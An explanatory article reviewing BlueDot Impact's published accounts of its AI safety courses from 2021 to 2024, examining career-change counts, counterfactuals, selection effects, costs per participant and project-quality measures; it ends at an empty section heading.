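# BlueDot Impact's reports on its own impact, 2022 to 2025

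## The organisation and its first self-assessment, 2021 to 2022

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in AI safety (work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm), AI governance (the laws, institutions and company policies relevant to the same danger) and biosecurity. Participants study in small groups, and the organisation hopes many will go on to work full-time in these fields. It also runs in-person programmes and gives grants to people changing careers. According to its *About us* page, the project began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026.

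The people who run BlueDot Impact's courses began publishing accounts of their results before the organisation existed. The earliest account dates from December 2021 and covers one summer course with 168 participants. Its main figure is the change in participants' career plans between the start and end of the course. BlueDot's later publications also use before-and-after figures, so it matters what such a change can prove.

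### From a reading group to a course

In 2020 the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss papers and blog posts. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, and experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. That November Dewi Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. Erwan was an organiser at Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group of the movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would cover the field in a sensible order.

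They tried it out between January and March 2021 on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, whom they hoped to train as facilitators. Ngo led one group of five and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. Ngo then revised the readings, and in late May Erwan opened applications for a second, larger round. Erwan had expected about 50 applications but received more than 250, perhaps partly because many people were in lockdown and looking for things to do online.

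The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, after artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual work. It began in mid-July with an introduction to machine learning. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and then met by video for an hour and a half with their cohort, a group of about five people who took the course together with a facilitator. They could then spend four more weeks on a project of their own. The organisers ranked everyone by prior knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, and put people with similar rankings in the same cohort. Cohorts interested in governance replaced the last three weeks of technical reading with a separate short curriculum.

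Other people had written almost everything on the reading list, which made the course easier to build. RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, had written its own materials and failed. In November 2021, toonalfrink compared the two courses in *RAISE post-mortem* and attributed their different outcomes more to this choice of materials than to funding, senior staff or time.

Some people already in the field doubted that the Cambridge course was needed. They said that good material existed and that anyone serious would work through it unaided, as they had. Others worried that the course would advertise AGI and inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. Most applicants expressed an interest in safety, which partly answers the second worry. The first is harder to dismiss because it depends on what participants would have done without the course.

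### The retrospective of December 2021

Erwan published *Retrospective on the Summer 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals* on 6 December 2021 and named transparency about the group's work as the first reason for writing it. GreaterWrong (2021), a site that mirrors the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the post with 67 points and three comments. The post takes well over thirty minutes to read, and much of it is practical advice for anyone wanting to organise something similar.

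The course had 28 facilitators, five of whom took two cohorts each. The number of participants depends on how far into the course one counts:

| Group | People | Share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 258 | n/a |
| Admitted | 168 | 100% |
| Attended at least three quarters of the discussions | about 120 | 71% |
| Answered the feedback survey by mid-November | 83 | 49% |

(Elsewhere in the post, Erwan gave the number of applications as 268.) The 71% attendance compares well with massive open online courses, where completion rates are often around 20%, but those courses accept anyone who signs up, and Erwan had rejected about a third of applicants.

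All the findings about participants come from the 83 who answered. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it, a rise of 10.5 percentage points. They gave both estimates in the same questionnaire, after the course had ended. Erwan preferred this to using the application forms because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment. Inflated applications would indeed have made the gain look too small. But people who have just spent two months on a subject may remember themselves as less committed than they were, which would make the gain look too large.

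Respondents, who spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, also judged it two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with that time. After the course, 42% were more concerned about the risks from AI, 5% were less concerned, 49% had not changed their view, and the rest were unsure. They gave the course 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would promote it to a friend interested in AI safety. The weekly exercises got the lowest rating, 5.7, because facilitators seldom mentioned them, so participants skipped them.

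There is much less evidence about knowledge. Participants rated the novelty of the readings at 6.9 out of 10, and many wrote that they now had a map of the field. Many also remained confused about several of its central ideas, including the difference between giving an AI system the right objective and getting it to adopt that objective. Erwan did not test participants before or after the course, and listed a survey of people's understanding as a possible improvement.

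Fifteen facilitators answered a separate survey. On average, they thought 1.5 members of a cohort were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. If those fifteen were typical, that makes about 50 people across the 33 cohorts, or three in ten of those admitted. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 50 were already that likely to do so in June.

Erwan mentioned participants who had since gone to work at machine learning laboratories, won scholarships from large grantmakers or started helping to build the field, but did not say how many. Erwan also gave no total cost, but mentioned a free book for each applicant, four paid Zoom accounts, and a $479-a-month subscription for pairing participants in one-to-one chats, which Erwan thought too expensive to buy. Facilitators in the next round were to receive £800 each. At the scale of summer 2021, those fees would total £22,400, or about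 £133 per participant, before any staff time.

The three comments were friendly. One reader thought the main benefit was a baseline of knowledge that other programmes could build on, another was grateful for the numbers and the list of uncertainties, and a third found the post very helpful and reported two dead links. None of them asked how much of the rise in career intentions was due to the course.

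### What a before-and-after count cannot show

Suppose that 100 people take a course. Ten of them work in AI safety when it begins, and 30 do a year later. The organiser can truthfully report a rise from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that another 100 people with the same backgrounds and interest applied but found the course full, and that the number of them working in AI safety rose from 10 to 25 over the same year. Twenty course members moved into the field, but judging by the second group, fifteen would have moved anyway, so the course accounts for about five.

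The counterfactual is what a participant would have done if the course had not existed. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators look for a comparison group of similar people who did not take the course, whose careers show what might have happened without it. The estimate depends heavily on how similar the two groups are. If the second hundred had been applicants whom the organiser rejected for weak qualifications, perhaps only four of them would have moved into the field, and the course would seem to account for sixteen moves. The extra eleven would be a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because a course admits people who were already likely to succeed.

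The 2021 survey had no comparison group, and there is good reason to suspect strong selection. Most people who took the course in its early years had already read a book or several blog posts on the subject before they applied. Respondents recalled starting out with a 57.5% chance of entering the field, so one would expect many of them to have later taken AI safety jobs even without the course.

Erwan asked participants directly what they would have done without the course, and their written answers are more informative than the "two to ten times" figure. One thought they would have spent another year or two reading technical papers now and then, and absorbed less. Another had already meant to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that the weekly sessions made leaving easier to plan. A third would probably have read most of the material eventually, but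 thought the course had led them to the best of it months or years sooner. Saving time is a real benefit, but a smaller one than starting a career that would never have happened otherwise, and a count of people in the field a year later does not separate the two. One participant came away more certain that strict AI safety work was not the right career, which may have been one of the most useful results of the summer even though it lowered the average.

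Events outside the course can also affect participants' motivation. In May 2023, Clifford started a thread of reflections on a later round on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant reported becoming much more motivated to work on AI but added that "it's hard to disentangle this increased motivation from recent events and other factors". ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier, and many people who had never heard of the course also became more interested in AI over those months.

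The rise of 10.5 points is an average over the 83 people who answered the survey. If the 85 who did not answer had not changed their plans at all, the average over everyone admitted would be about 5 points. The true average could be higher or lower, but people who dropped out of the course or ignored its survey are unlikely to be those it affected most. Erwan acknowledged that the respondents might not represent the whole group.

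The organisers could have used the 90 or so rejected applicants as a rough comparison group by asking them the same career question in the autumn, but Erwan reported no follow-up of them. They were not a perfect match for the participants, since Erwan had tried to pick people who fitted the target audience. But Erwan also admitted that the selection had been inconsistent and had probably excluded good candidates who wrote short answers. That inconsistency would have made the comparison more useful, because the more haphazard the admissions, the more the rejected applicants resemble the accepted ones.

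### Mistakes and promised changes

The first of the faults affecting evaluation was the application form's use of open questions. Some people wrote a great deal and others only a sentence, so the organisers struggled to compare applicants. Erwan replaced the form with a more explicit one that also asked about demographics, and promised to collect data on participants' next steps more systematically.

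Most of the other mistakes were organisational, and Erwan blamed many of them on running the course without a proper team. The scheduling software failed for people in India and confused almost everyone outside the British time zone. Only two social events took place, each with about ten people, although participants repeatedly named personal connections as one of the main benefits of the course. Project details came out in about the sixth week, and a talk on how research leads to impact came when the projects were nearly over. A few cohorts dwindled to nothing while others thrived. For the round planned for January to March 2022, Erwan promised a team, new scheduling software, better facilitator training and a willingness to move people out of failing cohorts, and hoped to add a careers fair.

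Erwan also meant to tell participants plainly that a career in AI safety would not suit all of them, especially while jobs were scarce, and that some might do more good working on other problems. This is slightly at odds with an impact assessment whose first item is a greater likelihood of pursuing such a career.

Erwan left open whether to expand the course, perhaps to 1,000 people a year or more, or to concentrate on the most promising applicants, and whether the organisers could identify them. The choice also affects measurement, because as a course gets better at picking people who will succeed, its alumni look more impressive but their success becomes weaker evidence of good teaching.

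### A separate organisation, without a report for 2022

Demand kept growing. Jamie Bernardi (2023) recalled in the magazine of his former Cambridge college that he began running the AI safety course in 2021 and expected to continue his own research alongside it, but the course took over. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation he did not name. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had first supported the project that June.

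In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact said that the team behind the AI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins wanted an organisation that could focus solely on courses. The founders believed that many people had the skills to work on important problems but needed support before making "the career-switching leap", and that a course would make the leap more likely. This is a claim about what people would do without a course, and the announcement included no figures to support it. Readers' questions were mostly about the name, which a biosecurity project already used.

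BlueDot appears to have published no report on its work as a whole for 2022. The earliest impact report on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* is a summary for 2023, dated 19 March 2024. In the longer report for that year, *Who we are* gives one total for everyone who had graduated from the AI safety courses since 2022. The organisation's history page puts the 2022 intake at 400 and calls that course its first, omitting the two rounds of 2021. In May 2024, Erwan published the first account of what became of the 2022 participants, reporting on their careers.

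## The 2023 impact report and the follow-up of the 2022 course

BlueDot published an impact report for 2023 on 19 March 2024, two months before the follow-up in May. Erwan wrote both. The impact report describes how the staff rebuilt the courses during 2023 and has no figures on anyone's career, while the follow-up is mostly about careers.

### The 2023 impact report

BlueDot Impact listed the report on its blog as a "summary", but a longer version doesn't seem to be public. The text headed *Who we are* appears to be the summary itself. In June 2024, BlueDot was still sending prospective donors to the summary for evidence of its impact.

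Erwan began with a theory of change, an explanation of how an organisation's activities are supposed to lead to the result it wants. BlueDot Impact first tries to find motivated people who could have a large effect on the world. It then teaches them part-time, for about five hours a week over two or three months, because it expects the most ambitious people to have demanding jobs already. After the course it helps them find ways to contribute, partly by working with recruiters at partner organisations. Erwan acknowledged that the impact of a course "relies on alumni taking action in the world".

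Most of the evidence in the report concerns how the courses were run. At the start of 2023, the course materials were on a static web page. The staff could not tell whether students had done the reading, had only patchy self-reports of who came to the discussions, and spent five to ten minutes on every request to change cohort. By the end of the year, students could tick off each reading online, a new video system recorded who attended, and software handled the cohort changes. The staff had also redesigned the course on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and designed new courses on AI governance and pandemics. About 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology took a pilot of the pandemics course.

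Erwan called the February 2023 end-of-course projects "totally unstructured and not helpful", but thought the October projects on pandemics had led to real collaboration and good work. BlueDot could start a course every month instead of every four or five months, without adding staff. Erwan also estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were using the curricula for their own courses.

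These changes made the courses cheaper to repeat and probably better to take, but they aren't evidence that more people went on to work on AI safety. Keeping attendance records was the most useful change for later evaluation, because it let evaluators compare the careers of people who came every week with those of people who dropped out early.

The only evidence about individual students is three testimonials. One student said they could now hold a conversation about AI governance with experts. Another said they had met a future collaborator through the course's chat channel, and the third had made contacts and met some of them again at conferences. All three students describe gaining knowledge or contacts, which fits the second step of the theory of change, and none mentions a new job. BlueDot chose the testimonials, so they aren't evidence of how common such experiences were.

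According to the report, over 2,000 people had graduated from the AI safety courses since 2022. This total is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures BlueDot gave elsewhere. Erwan did not say whether people had to finish a course to count as graduates, or how many graduates had since found work in the field.

### Counting the 2022 participants

The follow-up of 20 May 2024 was a response to that second gap. It covers the alignment course that ran from January to March 2022, under the same team but before BlueDot existed. In the call for facilitators, *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organisers named Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC as the body in charge. BlueDot later spun out of it, as the team explained in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. The results are therefore part of the founders' record, and the new organisation inherited them. (Erwan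 counted the course as the second round and the call for facilitators counted it as the third, presumably because of the pilot with ten group leaders in early 2021.)

The format had changed little since the previous summer. The organisers made offers to 342 of 450 applicants (76%), up from 65% in 2021.

BlueDot Impact used the application forms to find out how many of the 342 already worked on AI safety. The forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in the field, and career plans. The staff judged each person individually and counted 18. To find out what the alumni were doing two years later, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed the alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

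The staff then divided the increase of 105 according to what people had written in their applications. Twenty can be called redirected, since they had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, either because they planned a different one or because they had no plan. The other 85 had wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting there. Erwan believed the course accelerated them by helping them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

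| Group | People | Share of the 342 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety when admitted | 18 | 5% |
| Working on it roughly full-time in 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Increase | 105 | 31% |
| Redirected | 20 | 6% |
| Accelerated | 85 | 25% |

The follow-up is much better evidence than the 2021 survey, in which 83 volunteers estimated their own chances of entering the field. The staff waited two years, then checked what jobs people had instead of what they intended to do. They tried to trace everyone they had offered a place, including people who might have ignored a questionnaire. They also made a serious attempt to account for what would have happened without the course by separating the people it redirected from those it accelerated, since people who already meant to enter the field are the most likely to have entered it anyway.

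### Problems with the count

The published headline is that the share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. But 123 out of 342 is 36.0%. A figure of 37% would need a total of between 328 and 337 people, so Erwan may have left out a few people without saying so, or may have made a mistake. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The increase of 105 is also a net figure, 123 minus 18, but Erwan treated it as 105 specific people who entered the field. That is correct only if all 18 people who began in the field were still there in 2024. If three had left, 108 would have entered, and the groups of 20 and 85 would leave out three of them.

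A larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 342 really took the course. Facilitators mostly ignored the form for reporting attendance after each session, and Erwan wrote that in 2022 "we had no idea" who was doing the reading or turning up. Erwan nonetheless called the 123 people "graduates". In 2021, 71% of those admitted came to at least three quarters of the discussions. At that rate about 243 people would have done so in 2022, and if all 123 were among them, half of the regular attenders would now be in the field. It is equally possible that some of the 123 came twice and then stopped, in which case the course deserves little credit for their jobs. Good attendance records would have shown whether people who barely attended did just as well as those who came regularly, but not how much the course helped, because people who persist with a course are more motivated to begin with.

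Erwan did not report how many alumni answered the survey or what it asked them. The total of 123 may not depend heavily on the survey answers, since the staff also searched online. The judgement that the course redirected or accelerated someone depends on those answers much more, because a LinkedIn profile shows a person's job but seldom why they took it. The alumni who answered were reporting to the course's own organisers, two years later, on how much it had helped them.

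The staff also used different methods at the two dates. They judged the starting position from people's applications, and the later one by asking people and searching for signs of AI safety work. The more thorough later search would find more people, which may have exaggerated the increase. On the other hand, applicants had good reason to mention relevant experience, and by 2024 some people may have been doing safety work that left no trace online. Erwan did not define AI safety work or indicate that anyone outside the team had checked the classifications.

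The field itself was also growing. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The earlier count was less complete, so the real growth was probably slower. The newer data show growth of about 21% a year in technical work and 30% in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, which would mean 46% to 69% over two years. Employers were creating many new positions in the period Erwan examined, and people who had already planned to work on AI safety were well placed to fill them.

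An increase of 105 people from a single course is remarkably large, equal to more than a quarter of the 400 then working in the field. This may be partly because BlueDot counted more kinds of work. Several commenters on the growth analysis also thought its numbers were too low, especially for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one inferred from past revisions that it was missing a third to a half of the field. But the course had also become a usual first step for people interested in AI safety, so its alumni would take many of the new jobs even if it had changed few of their plans.

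As in 2021, Erwan reported no follow-up of the applicants without an offer (108 this time). Of the 342 people with offers, 324 were not yet working on AI safety, but Erwan did not say how many of those had wanted to. If 200 had, the 85 who succeeded would be 43% of them, which is lower than the 57.5% chance of entering the field that respondents to the 2021 survey recalled giving themselves before the course. That comparison is loose because those respondents had no two-year deadline. If only 100 had wanted to, the success rate would be 85%, which would be extraordinary.

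The 20 redirected people are the best remaining evidence that the course changed careers. They applied for a course on AI alignment, so they were already at least curious about the subject. Some had no career plan for the course to change, and the release of ChatGPT ten months after they started may have changed some people's plans by itself. In the body of the follow-up, Erwan wrote that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but the estimate in the conclusion includes all 20.

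### The cost of a career change

Erwan put the cost of the course at roughly £440 per student but did not calculate the cost per career change. If all 342 people with offers count as students, the course cost about £150,000, or about £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people in the field. This rough estimate assumes that the course caused the whole increase.

Dividing the whole cost by the 20 redirected people gives about £7,500 each. If "most" means 15 of the 20, the cost per person is about £10,000, and if it means 11, the smallest possible majority, it is nearly £13,700. These figures leave out any benefit to the other 85, so they are too high if the acceleration was real.

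The value of the acceleration depends on how much time people saved, which Erwan did not estimate. If each of the 85 started work a year sooner, the course added 85 years of work at a cost of about £1,770 a year, even without counting the people it redirected. If each started only a month sooner, it added seven years at about £21,000 a year. In 2025 a commenter on *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, an essay in favour of local AI safety groups, proposed a similar way to compare courses: multiply the quality of participants' later research by the years saved, then divide by the cost per participant. The essay's author replied that the best local groups might be more cost-effective than BlueDot, but doubted that anyone had examined the question very rigorously.

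The £440 is uncertain, because Erwan did not say what it included. With groups of four to six, 342 people would need 57 to 86 groups, so at £800 per group the facilitators would have cost £46,000 to £69,000. Two people also spent two weeks on applications, and one person then worked full-time on logistics for three months. All of this could fit within £150,000, with money left for software and other expenses.

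The figure may leave out other costs. Erwan did not say whether the budget covered Ngo's work designing the curriculum or the organisation's general overheads. Participants were unpaid, and if all 342 had studied for 4.8 hours a week, the average in 2021, they would have spent about 13,000 hours on the eight weeks of reading and discussion. Some of the 123 probably also needed further training, paid for by somebody else, before an employer would hire them.

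BlueDot's later costs per student were higher. In BlueDot's *Case for Support*, a fundraising document of 10 June 2024, Erwan put them at £1,200 in 2023 and expected them to fall to £550 in 2024. The 2023 figure may include the cost of new courses and websites, which would also benefit later students. If a course costing £1,200 per student had the same results as the 2022 course, each additional person in the field would cost about £3,900 and each redirected person about £20,500. At £550 per student, the figures would be about £1,800 and £9,400.

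Erwan expected later courses to do better than that, and much of the follow-up lists improvements since 2022. Besides the new software, BlueDot now closed cohorts with low attendance and moved their members to livelier ones. Instead of relying on last-minute messages to find facilitators, it recruited Teaching Fellows, who worked at least half-time, led five to ten groups each and had to pass a mock discussion to be hired. Erwan added that graduates now had far more opportunities in the field. These are good reasons for optimism, although the growth in opportunities also helps explain the increase that Erwan credited to the 2022 course.

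There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Until the start of 2023 the courses relied entirely on word of mouth, so people who applied for the 2022 course had probably heard of it from someone already interested in AI safety. By mid-2024 BlueDot was advertising on LinkedIn and elsewhere. People who apply after seeing an advertisement may be less likely to end up working in AI safety, but if they do, the course is more likely to be the reason.

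### Reception and reuse

The follow-up attracted little discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter was proud to be among the 123, and another congratulated BlueDot on its achievements. The only other comment was an automatic summary, which stated that the rise from 5% to 37% demonstrated the course's effectiveness. No one asked how many participants would have entered the field without the course.

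In the *Case for Support*, published three weeks after the follow-up, Erwan used the same percentages to help raise $5 million for 2024 to 2026. Erwan wrote that the 123 people "work in impactful AI safety roles", although the follow-up was only meant to establish that they worked on AI safety and did not assess what their work achieved. Erwan did not mention the division into 20 and 85, so a donor who read only this document could not tell that most of the newcomers had already wanted to enter the field.

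The most pointed criticism came on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, where a copy of the follow-up, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), appeared on 21 June. Its title originally described the rise from 5% to 37% as a rise in the share of people "having an impact". One reader, who liked the course overall, objected that the numbers showed only how many people now identified as working on AI safety, and that there were many other ways to have an impact. This reader also found the post too much like marketing to trust. A second reader had taken the title to mean that some measure had risen from 5% in one year's course to 37% in the next, and suggested leaving the numbers out. Erwan kept the numbers but changed "having an impact" to "working on AI safety", though the *Case for Support* still uses the word "impactful".

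## Measuring the courses themselves, 2024

The career figures in the *Case for Support* came from a course that had ended two years earlier. BlueDot also reviewed the alignment courses it started in March and June 2024, but those reviews contain no career figures. Adam Jones, who developed the curriculum, wrote in them mostly about attendance, projects and ratings of the readings. BlueDot published the review of the March course in three parts on 2 July, mainly for its own staff, but hoped applicants, local organisers and potential donors would also find it useful. It published the review of the June course on 30 October.

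### Why Jones did not count careers

BlueDot runs the course to get more people doing useful work on important problems. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, wrote that the staff would ideally measure this directly, but that it is very hard to find out whether graduates are helping and how much credit the course deserves. Even perfect answers would come late, because many people need more training before they can contribute much. Bernardi similarly wrote in a 2024 essay on education that teaching someone machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, while the course took five hours a week for eight weeks.

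Jones therefore used proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for the outcome that matters. Jones assumed that, all else being equal, more accepted participants, higher ratings, better attendance, better understanding, and more and better projects were improvements. The advantage of proxies over career figures is that they are available sooner. Staff who learn in week six that a reading is confusing can replace it before the next round, whereas the results for the 2022 course arrived after BlueDot had redesigned it.

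BlueDot's measures of promising participants can also miss the people who matter most. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, called two of them "highly lossy proxies for impact" and gave examples of people they overlooked. One participant worked in national security and could not share a project. A couple of others, including some in senior government or think-tank roles, skipped the project to focus on more important work. PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project (27%) and postdocs and professors the least likely (6%), which probably reflects free time more than how much each group will contribute to the field.

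Bernardi thought the effect on careers was both slow and impossible to know. He argued that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual" (quoted in Thomas-Walters, 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*). He recommended measuring more specific aims, such as how many people completed a project that would help them towards a career.

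Bernardi is right about any one participant, but a comparison group could still show the courses' average effect, and BlueDot could probably have drawn one from the applicants it turned down. The staff ranked applicants from "strong no" to "strong yes" and accepted most of those in the top two ranks and some in the middle. They had too few facilitators to take everyone they might have wanted.

The rankings also predicted little about how accepted people would do. Of those ranked "strong yes", 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 30%. Facilitators recommended more of the "strong yes" group, though (11% compared with 5%). If applicants just above and just below the admission line were also hard to tell apart, a later gap between their careers would be largely due to the course. Thomas-Walters proposed this comparison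 for AI safety programmes in general, using public information to check who works full-time in the field eighteen months after the admission decision. It would need many applicants near the line and would measure the effect only on them.

Jones looked up a few rejected applicants on LinkedIn. They appeared to be seriously trying to enter AI safety, or to have succeeded, and Jones concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. They also made progress after BlueDot rejected them, so a systematic count of such applicants would have been more useful than a few spot checks.

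Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal advocacy, had already gone further by running a randomised trial. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how it randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course and turned away the rest. Six months later, the invited group reported more promising changes to their career plans, but their attitudes were no different from the control group's. More of the control group had not answered the second survey, so the two sets of respondents were no longer properly comparable, and a reanalysis by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found no statistically significant differences. Animal Advocacy Careers also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids that problem. Those results looked promising, but they covered only 7.5 to 13 months, which is probably too short for most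 people to act on a new plan.

### Attendance and projects

The March 2024 course was BlueDot's first alignment course in a year, and its participants were much more likely to stay to the end than those in the previous round.

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | about 44% | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submissions judged high-quality | n/a | 42% | 56% |
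| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | n/a | 15% | 28% |

Jones (2024) acknowledged in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the 44% is only a best estimate, because BlueDot Impact was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023. For March 2024, Jones gave 74% in the first review and 71% in the second, without explaining the change. Jones thought attendance slipped in June because the course had a new eighth session. But in March it had fallen by only one point between the last two learning sessions, so an extra week may not explain the whole drop.

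Attendance is also an imperfect sign of effort. Some people in the March project phase met their facilitator one-to-one instead of joining their group, and others preferred to work alone. BlueDot tried automatically removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but Jones (2024) reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that a bug removed some of the wrong people.

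The rise in submitted projects from 17% to 50% exaggerates the improvement since 2023, when projects were, according to BlueDot Impact, more about career planning than research. The rise from 36% to 50% is more meaningful because both 2024 courses asked for substantial independent work. BlueDot Impact also called the 2023 round the first with projects, although participants in the 2021 course could do one too.

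Several changes could account for it. In March, the staff had regrouped participants by project topic after the learning phase, and attendance immediately fell from 74% to 54%. Facilitators complained that the new groups had no bond. In June, participants stayed with their original cohort, set explicit goals, and had templates for the proposal and final write-up. They could also look at good projects from March. Jones thought these changes had probably helped, but the staff made them all in the same round, so it is impossible to say which mattered.

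Some of the improvement could also have come from having different participants. BlueDot had changed its application form and stopped advertising to university students, whose projects had tended to be worse.

### Whether the projects were better

For the March course, a high-quality project had to be clear, novel, useful to other people and directly relevant to AI safety. The share of submissions that counted as high-quality rose by 14 percentage points in June. If the standard stayed the same, this rise is impressive, because a course that gets more people to submit something might also receive more weak work.

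A change of judges may explain the difference between the June scores and the earlier ones. Staff, facilitators and other contacts had judged the earlier projects. For June, BlueDot advertised for judges and gave applicants a trial project to mark. The new judges used a rubric, but they may still have been more generous than the old ones. Jones did not report having them rescore any March projects, which would have been an easy way to check.

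The write-up template also makes the scores harder to compare. Clear communication counted towards the score, and BlueDot had publicised the criteria earlier than before, so participants could have earned higher marks by presenting research of the same quality more clearly. That would help readers, but it would be a smaller achievement than better research. Jones judged that writing had improved slightly and that most people's ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones had gone from "poor" to "okay".

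### A randomised test of feedback

BlueDot Impact's staff had time to review only about half of the June project proposals, so they chose which ones to review at random and used the rest as a comparison group. They commented on 41 proposals, suggesting ways to narrow the project or make it more novel or useful, and left 40 without comments. They excluded one other proposal because its author had asked for feedback. Participants in both groups still received comments from their cohort and facilitator. Judges then scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria, with research quality counting double in the total. BlueDot Impact published the results on 21 October 2024.

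| | Staff feedback | No staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total, out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. BlueDot described the 49% and 60% as shares of submitted projects, but they match 20 of 41 and 24 of 40, which suggests they are shares of all the proposals.

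BlueDot concluded that feedback had not improved the number or quality of projects, but the test was too small to establish that. With about 40 proposals in each group, it was likely to detect only an effect of roughly 30 percentage points or more. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 33 points in the share of high-quality projects to a rise of about 10. A modest benefit is still possible, though it might not justify so much staff time.

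The staff suggested three untested explanations: participants already got enough feedback from their groups, the comments dealt with ideas when beginners mostly struggle with execution, and early criticism may have discouraged people. Because the choice was random, it did not depend on motivation or ability, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between March and June. The staff could have used the same method to fill some of the scarce places on the course itself.

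### What participants learned

Jones thought that the course taught knowledge very well but was only "okay" at building motivation and skills. For interviews published in September, BlueDot Impact asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. They had studied it about eight weeks earlier. Most gave a vague but correct account, and few could describe the detailed steps. This is better evidence of learning than anything from 2021, when Erwan did not test participants, but it covers only people who completed the learning phase. The staff invited several who had dropped out, but none replied.

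A common problem with motivation was that participants did not grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot most wanted them to work on. Jones blamed the second session, "What is AI alignment?", which was also the only one whose readings averaged 4 out of 5 or less. The session on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints, often because people found it too difficult. As many interviewees thought the course focused too much on long-term dangers as thought it focused too much on near-term ones.

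The weakness in skills may matter more for careers, because hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter AI safety often lacked critical thinking, clear writing and research judgement. Jones acknowledged that the staff had not been deliberate enough about teaching these skills. Jones also considered accepting only applicants who already had them, but few would have qualified.

Jones also regretted how BlueDot had handled some of the small cohorts. As attendance fell, staff disbanded the smallest ones and moved their members to others, so some people had to meet at a different time. In one case staff gave little warning and did not offer the group the option to continue, which Jones called "likely a mistake". Erwan had listed closing poorly attended cohorts among the improvements since 2022, but participants and facilitators found the closures frustrating.

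### Advertising and plans for growth

About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted for the March course had heard of it through a recommendation. To expand, it needed to reach others, but its first attempts went badly. LinkedIn advertisements for the March course brought in few participants. A third of them dropped out, and none submitted a high-quality project.

Advertising for June cost about £228 per accepted applicant on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, at 17p each, but each application cost £1,575 and BlueDot accepted nobody from there. These costs depend partly on judgement, because BlueDot gave an advertisement partial credit when an applicant had also heard of the course elsewhere. BlueDot had no figures yet on how many of these recruits finished. If LinkedIn recruits did as well as the average June participant, LinkedIn advertising cost about £810 per high-quality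 project.

In the *Case for Support*, BlueDot Impact said it had trained 800 people in 2023 and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. It also planned five to ten new courses for 2025 and a platform for student groups that ran their own versions of the courses. A donation of $200,000 to $400,000 would pay for a round of 400 people, or $500 to $1,000 each. This is consistent with the £550 per student that Erwan expected for 2024. Finding one participant through LinkedIn, at £228, would use about two-fifths of that £550.

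The career results of the 2022 course could hardly have continued at this scale. At the same rate, 8,000 participants would add nearly 2,500 workers to a field that had about 1,100 in 2025. Some of the 8,000 would have studied biosecurity instead, but the gap is still very large.

Open Philanthropy soon recommended nearly all of the $5 million BlueDot had asked for. *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024) gives the amount as about $4.98 million over two years. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, now lists the August 2024 award as $2.47 million in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024), after a change in February 2025.

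The *Case for Support* set targets for people trained and courses built, but not for how many people would go on to relevant work. In the June review, Jones mentioned an internal project, "operation priority paths", meant to bring BlueDot closer to measuring its real goal. Jones left the details for another article, which BlueDot appears not to have published.

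## Headline figures, large grants and outside scrutiny, 2025 to 2026

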